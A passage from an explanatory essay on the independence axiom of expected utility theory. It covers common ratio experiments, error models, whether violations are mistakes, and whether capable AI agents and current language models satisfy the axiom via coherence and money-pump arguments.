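The contradiction in the common ratio test depends on reduction as well as substitutability, so the pattern alone doesn't show which axiom failed. In 1990 the economist Uzi Segal distinguished two forms of independence. Compound independence applies to lotteries played in stages. It requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a 25% chance of playing A to a 25% chance of playing B. Mixture independence applies to one-stage lotteries with the final probabilities already worked out. A person who violates reduction can obey compound independence and still show the common ratio pattern.

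A third question can separate the two explanations. The respondent chooses between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, but must choose in advance, knowing that she has a 25% chance of receiving the chosen prize and a 75% chance of getting nothing. Substitution requires the same choice as in the sure-thing question, while reduction requires the same choice as in the scaled-down question. Someone with the common ratio pattern chose differently in those two questions, so she violates reduction if she now picks the $3,000 and substitution if she picks the 80% chance.

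A 1992 experiment by Carlin, included in Blavatskyy and colleagues' data, used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities and amounts. The common ratio pattern appeared in 38 of 95 people (40%) who saw ordinary probabilities, but in only 21 of 97 (22%) who saw compound lotteries. This suggests that some people violate the theory because they don't combine the stages. However, describing the chances as frequencies also reduced the share, to 34 of 119 (29%), so clearer presentation may explain some of the drop. Even with compound lotteries, the pattern was seven times as common as its reverse, so failing to combine the stages is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

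*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Benjamin and colleagues in which people first answered simple and compound versions of a problem separately. When they later saw both versions together, on average they revised their choices to agree with the independence axiom.

Experimenters often pay subjects for one of their choices, drawn at random, which turns the whole experiment into a compound lottery. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) acknowledges that this scheme assumes one form of the axiom, compound independence. Researchers can therefore use the scheme to test the other form, mixture independence, but not compound independence itself.

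### How common the effect is

Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalyzed 143 experimental designs from 39 articles, with 14,909 observations. The common ratio pattern was significantly more frequent than its reverse in 85 designs and less frequent in 15, with no clear difference in the other 43.

The design of the experiment strongly affects whether the common ratio effect appears. The effect is more likely when the chances of winning shrink by a larger factor, when the smaller prize is close to the larger one, and when the sums are large but hypothetical. With real money, larger prizes make it less likely. In one experiment with a top prize of $40, the researcher varied the smaller prize. When it was about $35, 14 of 93 people showed the common ratio pattern and 6 showed the reverse. When it was about $15, 5 showed the common ratio pattern and 31 showed the reverse.

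### Can random error explain it?

People don't always answer the same question the same way. In *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024) asked 115 students in Zurich each question 11 times, and every student changed an answer at least once.

Switching of this kind can produce a common ratio effect in people who obey the axiom. Suppose $3,000 has a utility of 0.85 for a woman, on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for $4,000. For her, a sure $3,000 is better than an 80% chance of $4,000 by 0.05. In the scaled-down question the difference is a quarter as large, 0.0125, so the same random error causes more wrong choices. If the errors are normally distributed and she picks the better option 80% of the time in the sure-thing question, she will pick it about 58% of the time in the scaled-down one. She will then show the common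 ratio pattern about 33% of the time and the reverse about 12%.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 participants for valuations instead of choices in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*. For Kahneman and Tversky's problem, an analyst would ask what sure sum is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, and what sum, offered with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Someone who obeys the axioms has the same true answer to both questions. If errors raise and lower the answers equally, the average answers to the two questions should match. The researchers found no evidence of a systematic preference behind the common ratio effect.

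Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that errors in valuations don't always cancel out. Suppose a man's utility is the square root of the sum he receives, so an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth $2,560 to him. If he misjudges utility by 5 units, up or down with equal probability, his answers to the sure-sum question will average $2,585. In the scaled-down question, the same error has four times the effect on the utility of the sum he names, and his answers will average $2,960. His average valuations therefore show a common ratio effect even though he obeys the axiom. With other patterns of error, the averages could hide a real common ratio effect. Counting how often one valuation exceeds the other avoids this distortion, but that method can also fail if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

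The recommended alternative is a stricter choice test. It counts a common ratio effect only if the safer option gets at least half the choices in the sure-thing question and the riskier option gets at least half in the scaled-down question, with a strict majority in one of them. The woman in the example above would pass this test, because she chooses the safer option more than half the time in both questions. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In the 2024 data, each occurs in 10% of cases.

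The stricter test can still give the wrong result when people in a group have different preferences. Suppose everyone obeys the axiom, 80% prefer the sure $3,000, and 20% strongly prefer the gamble. If the larger group chooses at random in the scaled-down question and nobody makes other errors, only 40% will choose the 25% chance of $3,000. The test would then find a violation even though everyone's preferences obey the axiom. Echenique and Tserenjigmid respond that a test which allows for every such possibility would almost never reject expected utility. In their simulations of people who follow prospect theory, such a test rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 runs, while the stricter test rejected it in 9,727.

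The Zurich experiment avoids the problem of mixed groups by analyzing each person separately. It uses response times, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Suppose that, whatever time limit the analyst picks, a student chose A within the limit at least as often as B, and more often for some limits. Then every model in a broad class that fits the student's choices and response times gives A the higher utility, regardless of how the errors are distributed. This method identified a preference in 89% of cases.

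One question offered a choice between a sure 16 Swiss francs and an 80% chance of 21, and the scaled-down version divided both chances by four, to 25% and 20%. Across three such problems, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that 9% to 14% of students with identifiable preferences preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and 52% to 65% did after scaling down. This is strong evidence that the effect is more than random error, at least for students and problems of this type.

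*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the 2024 experiment, found the common ratio effect with valuations too. It tested 2,102 participants on 20 combinations of probabilities. The preference behind the effect became stronger as the chances shrank by a larger factor, and it disappeared when they shrank only a little. For the Allais paradox, the study found the usual effect near Allais's own probabilities but the reverse across much of the range. So people do violate independence systematically, but the direction and size of the violation depend on the probabilities.

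### Setting up a test

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in design, so anyone running a test should pay attention to the following points.

- **Choose similar options.** The sure sum should be close to the average payout of the gamble. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a prospect theory chooser on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and only 383 produced a common ratio pattern. In all of those, the sure sum was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the average payout.
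- **Vary the common ratio.** A single ratio can't show whether the effect is general. Including both 0.25 and 0.75, for example, would show whether it fades when the chances shrink less.
- **Repeat the questions.** Repetition shows how often people contradict themselves when nothing has changed. The repeats should be spread out so that respondents don't simply copy their last answer.
- **Record each person's pair of answers.** Group percentages hide how many people violated the axiom, and in which direction.
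- **Include a two-stage version.** Without it, the test can't distinguish a failure of substitution from a failure of reduction.

### Are violations mistakes?

A common ratio pattern shows that someone violated the theory, but they may regret it once it is pointed out. Savage changed his answer to Allais's problem and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether other people react the same way. They asked 110 people, mainly students, which general rules they wanted to follow, and could later use a chosen rule to make a paid decision for them. The participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, drop the rule or keep both.

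The list also included the opposite of each axiom, to check whether people would agree with any statement. 83% selected independence, and only 14% selected its opposite. But 75% of those who selected independence then violated it at least once. A second experiment, with 500 people online, focused on this axiom. The table shows what people did about each violation.

| Rule violated | Number of violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule | Other changes |
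|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Opposite rule, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Opposite rule, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases across all six axioms, so other researchers often cite the study as evidence that violations are mistakes. The figures for independence are much weaker. Online, people were just as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite rule as to fit independence, even though the opposite rule makes little sense as a principle. Some of them probably didn't understand the rules, since those who scored higher on comprehension questions were more likely to select independence and less likely to select its opposite.

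Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and found no evidence that people see violations of independence as mistakes. The evidence held up only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite its similar name, the latter is a different condition, which says that removing an option a person didn't choose shouldn't change the choice. Their new experiment with 451 participants confirmed the result for the independence of irrelevant alternatives but did not test the independence axiom discussed here. They suspect that people find it harder to notice violations of axioms that involve mixtures of lotteries.

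Herweg and colleagues discuss several problems with the original design. Placing sensible axioms next to absurd ones may make the sensible ones look better. The abstract presentation also hides reasons for breaking an axiom, such as wanting to avoid regret. People who never selected an axiom had no chance to reconsider their violations of it. In their own experiment, Herweg and colleagues removed the absurd rules, made it easy to compare the lotteries' outcomes, and let everyone revise.

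In the study, about 70% of the violations that could be clearly classified were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choices and ended up rejecting the axiom. The study also tested branch independence, the part of the independence axiom that the Allais paradox challenges, but not the full axiom. Intentional violations of branch independence were also more common than mistakes. The study deliberately used lotteries that might cause regret, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to risky choices in general.

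Another way to test the axiom's appeal is to give people arguments for it. Humphrey and Kruse did this in 2024 and found that violations of independence persisted after participants read Savage's case for the axiom. This confirmed the result of a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, which had only 29 participants and no real payments. Most people like independence as an abstract rule, but the evidence that they want to correct their own violations of it is weak.

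### Redescribing the outcomes

Someone who defends a common ratio pattern can say that "nothing" after turning down a sure $3,000 is a different outcome from plain "nothing".

Suppose $4,000 has a utility of 1 for a man, $3,000 has a utility of 0.75, and nothing has a utility of 0. If he would regret turning down a sure $3,000 and then losing, so that losing has a utility of −0.3, an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.74, and he takes the $3,000. In the scaled-down question he feels no such regret. A 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 0.1875 and a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 0.20, so he takes the chance of $4,000. His choices fit expected utility theory if the outcomes are described as including regret.

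The reply is reasonable if he really cares about regret, but it can also excuse choices that look much worse. Herweg and colleagues used the following problem, in which a random draw determines which column applies.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Option 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both options have a 20% chance of €30. Option 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and option 2 only a 38% chance, so option 1 is better if only the money matters. But in the last column, someone who picked option 1 gets nothing and sees that option 2 would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3, 42% of 90 subjects chose option 2. Expected utility theory allows option 2 as well if regret is part of the outcome.

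Redescribing outcomes makes utilities harder to measure and can also make the axiom untestable. If an analyst can add any feeling to the description of an outcome after seeing the choice, no pattern of choices can violate the axiom.

An analyst can limit redescription by requiring evidence of regret beyond the choice it is supposed to explain. The analyst can show a client the same lotteries twice, once in a table that lines up the outcomes and once in words. In earlier experiments, regret-like choices were much less common when the lotteries were described in words. If the client's choice changes with the format, the analyst should ask which choice the client stands by before including regret in the utilities.

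## Must an AI agent obey the axiom?

Many people break the independence axiom, and there is little evidence that they want to correct themselves. Some AI researchers expect advanced AI agents to be different. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, has three steps:

1. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will accept some series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.
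2. Capable AI agents will avoid such losses.
3. Capable AI agents will therefore behave as if they maximize expected utility.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) traces the argument to Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it in 2015. If the argument works, an analyst could measure an AI agent's utilities with reference lotteries without running into the inconsistencies that people show.

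### A money pump for the common ratio pattern

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an AI agent has the common ratio pattern. It prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. A gate opens with 25% probability.

1. The agent holds a ticket that pays $3,000 if the gate opens.
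2. For $1, a trader offers to swap it for a ticket that gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the gate opens. This amounts to a 20% chance of $4,000, which the agent prefers, so it pays.
3. If the gate stays shut, both tickets are worthless and the agent has lost $1.
4. If the gate opens, the trader offers a sure $3,000 in place of the 80% chance, for another $1. The agent prefers the sure sum and pays again.

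The agent ends up with what its first ticket would have given it, less $1 or $2. The pump needs several assumptions:

- The agent accepts reduction, so it treats the gate followed by an 80% chance as a 20% chance.
- Its preferences are strong enough that it will pay a small fee to act on them.
- "Nothing" is the same outcome to the agent whether or not it has turned down a sure $3,000.
- Once the gate opens, the agent considers only what is still possible and ignores its earlier plan.
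- It doesn't look ahead to the second trade when it considers the first.

Most of the debate is about the last two.

### Looking ahead and sticking to a plan

An agent that looks ahead knows it will take the $3,000 if the gate opens. It sees that the first swap buys nothing and keeps its original ticket. But foresight exposes it to a different trade, which Gustafsson (2020) describes in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. With the same sums, the agent chooses between two tickets:

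- The open ticket is free. If the gate opens, the agent can choose between $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000.
- The sealed ticket costs $1. If the gate opens, the agent gets the 80% chance of $4,000 and has no further choice.

The agent expects to take the $3,000 if it has the choice, so it values the open ticket as a 25% chance of $3,000. It prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, even after the $1 fee, so it buys the sealed ticket, although the open ticket offered the same gamble for free.

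In 1990 Edward McClennen proposed another solution, called resolute choice. A resolute agent chooses a whole plan at the start and follows it even if it would later prefer a different choice. Here it takes the open ticket, and if the gate opens, it keeps the 80% chance and turns down the $3,000, so it never pays a fee.

*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, defends this approach. It starts from the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each point, considers only what is still possible. The essay argues that carrying out plans is enough to stop the pump, so an agent can drop the second condition and break the axiom safely.

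The problem arises when the gate opens and the agent turns down a sure sum it would otherwise prefer. In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley summarizes Gustafsson's objection that the agent either acts against its preferences at that moment, which seems irrational, or has changed them, which does not defend the original ones. The reply in the discussion was that an agent can have preferences about the whole course of events, and that these never change.

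The reply is consistent, but it makes the agent's choices depend on its history. An agent that reaches the open gate as part of a plan keeps the gamble, while an identical agent that starts from there takes the $3,000. The first agent has to remember its plan and know when the decision problem began. Still, we can predict what AI agents will do without settling whether resolute choice is rational. If developers train an agent to stick to its plans, the pump won't work on it.

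### Why substitutability is harder to defend

Gustafsson's simplest argument against the common ratio pattern involves no fees and uses only two principles. The first is that an agent should never follow a plan if, at any point it can reach, it prefers another plan available there. The second is that an agent with rational preferences can, in every possible situation, avoid breaking any requirement of rationality. An agent with the common ratio pattern breaks the first principle whatever it does, because it prefers the plan of keeping the gamble before the gate opens and prefers to take the $3,000 afterwards. By the second principle, its preferences are therefore irrational. A defender of resolute choice would reject the first principle, which requires an agent to abandon a plan as soon as it prefers another.

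This argument works only against agents that reverse a strict preference. Gustafsson invents a theory to show violations that the argument doesn't cover. In this theory, outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling, and the value of a lottery is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that follows the theory values neutral and cancelling outcomes equally, at zero. But a 50% chance of a good outcome is worth 0.5 if the other outcome is neutral and 0 if it is cancelling. The agent therefore violates substitutability, even though its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing never reverses a strict preference.

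To argue against violations like this one, Gustafsson needs three more assumptions:

- Transitivity.
- Continuity of strict preference: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when every outcome of X becomes worse by some small amount.
- Dominance: a lottery gets better if one of its outcomes improves, the others get no worse and the probabilities stay the same.

The man in the earlier cross-check valued $400 the same as a 60% chance of $1,000, but he valued a 50% chance of $400 the same as only a 24% chance of $1,000. Suppose an AI agent has these preferences and faces a gate that has a 50% chance of opening. One ticket pays $400 if the gate opens. A second ticket gives a 60% chance of $1,000 if the gate opens, which is a 30% chance overall. The agent prefers the second ticket because it values the first the same as only a 24% chance of $1,000.

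1. By continuity of strict preference, the agent still prefers the $1,000 ticket if it comes with a small fee, say $1, that is due whatever happens.
2. By dominance, a fee that is due only if the gate opens is better still. By transitivity, the agent prefers the $1,000 ticket with this smaller burden to the $400 ticket.
3. Once the gate is open, the agent faces a 60% chance of $1,000 less the $1 fee. By dominance this is worse than the same chance without a fee, which is as good as $400. By transitivity, the agent now prefers $400.

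The agent prefers the $1,000 ticket before the gate opens and the $400 afterwards. This is a strict reversal, like the common ratio pattern, so the two principles now apply.

An agent may escape the argument by not meeting one of its extra assumptions. The man who breaks ties in favour of tea whenever he might get no drink also violates substitutability. If he wouldn't give up even a penny for tea, the first step fails. If an agent can't compare $400 with a 60% chance of $1,000, the third step fails, because the fee makes the gamble worse than before but not worse than $400.

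| Violation | Example | What Gustafsson assumes besides the two principles |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B, but worse in a mixture | Common ratio pattern | Nothing |
| The choice between A and B depends on what both options share | Allais paradox | Continuity of strict preference and a weaker form of dominance |
| A and B are equally good, but A is better in a mixture | $400 and a 60% chance of $1,000 | Continuity of strict preference, dominance and transitivity |
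| The agent can't compare A and B, but can compare their mixtures | Careers in law and music | Completeness |

### Agents that can't compare some options

Completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two options, is part of the ordering axiom and a weak point of the coherence argument. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility exactly when it satisfies the axioms. The theorem isn't about losses, so the coherence argument needs a money pump for each axiom. Thornley has argued, as Bales notes, that no money pump for completeness succeeds when the question is how AI agents will behave.

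Suppose an agent can't compare a career in law with one in music, and still can't if the law career pays $100 less. It might swap law for music, and then music for the lower-paid law career. But it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it knows which trades are coming and its strict preferences are transitive, this rule never makes it act against its preferences. By contrast, a resolute agent with the common ratio pattern has to turn down a sure $3,000 that it prefers at that moment.

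One reply is that an agent's past choices would settle more and more of its later choices, so its preferences would eventually look complete to an observer. Whether they would depends on what the preferences are about. An observer who records only the careers may see a complete ranking, while one who records whole sequences of trades may not. Others doubt that a highly capable and useful AI system would have gaps in its preferences, and ask for a realistic example. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for modelling AI behaviour.

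This dispute affects substitutability less than it might seem. The axiom doesn't apply to options an agent can't compare. Gustafsson's argument against the common ratio pattern doesn't assume completeness, so it also applies to agents with incomplete preferences.

### Can an agent do well without the axiom?

*On The Independence Axiom* gives an example of an agent that supposedly breaks the axiom and prospers. It comes from ergodicity economics, developed by Ole Peters and collaborators, in which an agent maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth. If a repeated bet raises wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40% with equal probability, average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so someone who stakes everything each time will almost certainly be ruined in the long run.

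Commenters objected that an agent maximizing the expected logarithm of its wealth would also refuse to stake everything, and such an agent satisfies independence. The essay's author answered that the two agents differ when gains add up instead of compounding, because the growth maximizer then becomes risk-neutral. Another commenter thought the approach violates completeness, since it has no single scale on which to compare a compounding bet with an additive one. The example doesn't show that a capable agent gains anything by breaking independence.

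The essay also defends the Allais pattern, partly by arguing that someone with a large safety net can take more risk. One commenter pointed out that people in the Allais pattern do the opposite, playing safe when a million is almost certain and gambling when they will probably get nothing.

### Would capable AI agents avoid the losses?

Even if every violation can lead to a loss, AI developers may not remove them all. Bales accepts that developers and competition will push AI systems towards competence, but he doubts that this pressure will eliminate every exploitable preference.

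Obeying the axiom has limited benefits for an AI agent. To profit from the common ratio pattern, a trader must know the agent's preferences, be able to offer the right gambles and find it worth the trouble. Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect the agent from a trader who lies or understands the market better. Exact expected utility maximization takes too much computation when an agent's picture of the world is detailed, and developers could spend the same effort on other skills. Bales observes that many company boards face ruthless competition yet decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclical preferences.

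Bales also finds no money pump for continuity. An agent that refuses every risk of some catastrophe will pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of it. That may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. An AI agent could therefore obey substitutability but violate continuity, and an analyst then couldn't put its preferences on a single scale.

As with regret, redescribing the outcomes can make an apparent loss fit expected utility theory. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. This looks like a money pump, but the agent's choices can maximize expected utility if "an apple at the end" is a different outcome from "an apple at the start". The theory makes useful predictions only if the analyst can say in advance which outcomes the agent cares about.

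Bales is left with the weaker but more plausible claim that the risk of exploitation will push AI agents closer to expected utility maximization, mainly in situations they often encounter or where exploitation is a serious danger. An agent that trades securities all day would face more of this pressure than one that drafts letters.

### Do current models obey the axiom?

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of language models on the axioms. In the independence test, a model chose between two options, then between mixtures of each with the same third option. In one question, the choice was between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The score was the share of cases in which the model's preference stayed the same. Models that reason in writing before they answer complied with the axioms more often than models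 that answer directly.

This is a weak test of independence. The prompt told the model to maximize its monetary gain, so the answers show how well it followed that instruction and reveal little about its own preferences. In the example, the first option is never worse and sometimes better, so even an agent with the common ratio pattern would choose it. The test checked for changes in strict preferences, but not whether a model would swap equally good options.

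Another experiment in the study gives indirect but better evidence. The models chose between a sure $10 to $100 and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning, whose average payout was 5% to 15% above or below the sure sum. The prompt set no goal. With written reasoning turned on, Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, almost always took the option with the higher average payout and treated probabilities nearly at face value. An agent that always takes the higher average payout obeys the axiom. In the common ratio test, it takes the chance of $4,000 both times, because the average payout is $3,200 against $3,000 in the first choice and $800 against $750 in the second.

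However, the model's preferences changed with the prompt. When instructed to act as if it were afraid, it almost never gambled. Someone who can change an agent's prompt could exploit such shifts even if the agent obeys the axiom under each prompt.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report that twelve models violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from the substitutability axiom. The models chose between investment portfolios by producing a single token, the unit of text a model generates in one step. Adding a clearly worse third portfolio could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. All twelve models were averse to risk, unlike Qwen-3-4B in the other experiment, possibly because they could not reason in writing first. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to closely match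 chosen levels of risk aversion, so developers have some control over these preferences.

The most relevant study, *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), compared a model's utility for a lottery with the probability-weighted average of its utilities for the outcomes, which should be equal if the model maximizes expected utility. According to *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews's (2026) review of the wider research, larger models largely satisfied the axioms, but later tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial inconsistency, so the result remains contested. Even a model that matches closely on average could show a common ratio pattern at certain probabilities.

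Two related results concern different axioms. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that money pumps can exploit language models, but the pumps relied on intransitive preferences. Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide between two goods or investments, and its average consistency scores were above 0.997 out of 1. Those scores measure how well some utility function fits the choices, but that function doesn't have to be an expected utility function.

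Andrews proposes a more demanding test in which the model divides a budget among assets that each pay out in only one possible state of the world, at prices that change from round to round. Echenique and Saito (2015) proved that the choices meet a certain condition exactly when a single set of probabilities and a single utility function that is not risk-seeking can explain them all. Andrews found no study that had applied such a test to a language model.

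A common ratio test would be simpler. The tester would ask the sure-thing question, the scaled-down question and the two-stage version, without telling the model to maximize money. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout and wording each problem in several ways, since a model's answer can change with the wording. Using outcomes other than money, such as hours of work saved or patients treated, would also help. With sums of money, a reasoning model may simply calculate the averages, and the test would show little about how it handles outcomes with no obvious numerical value.
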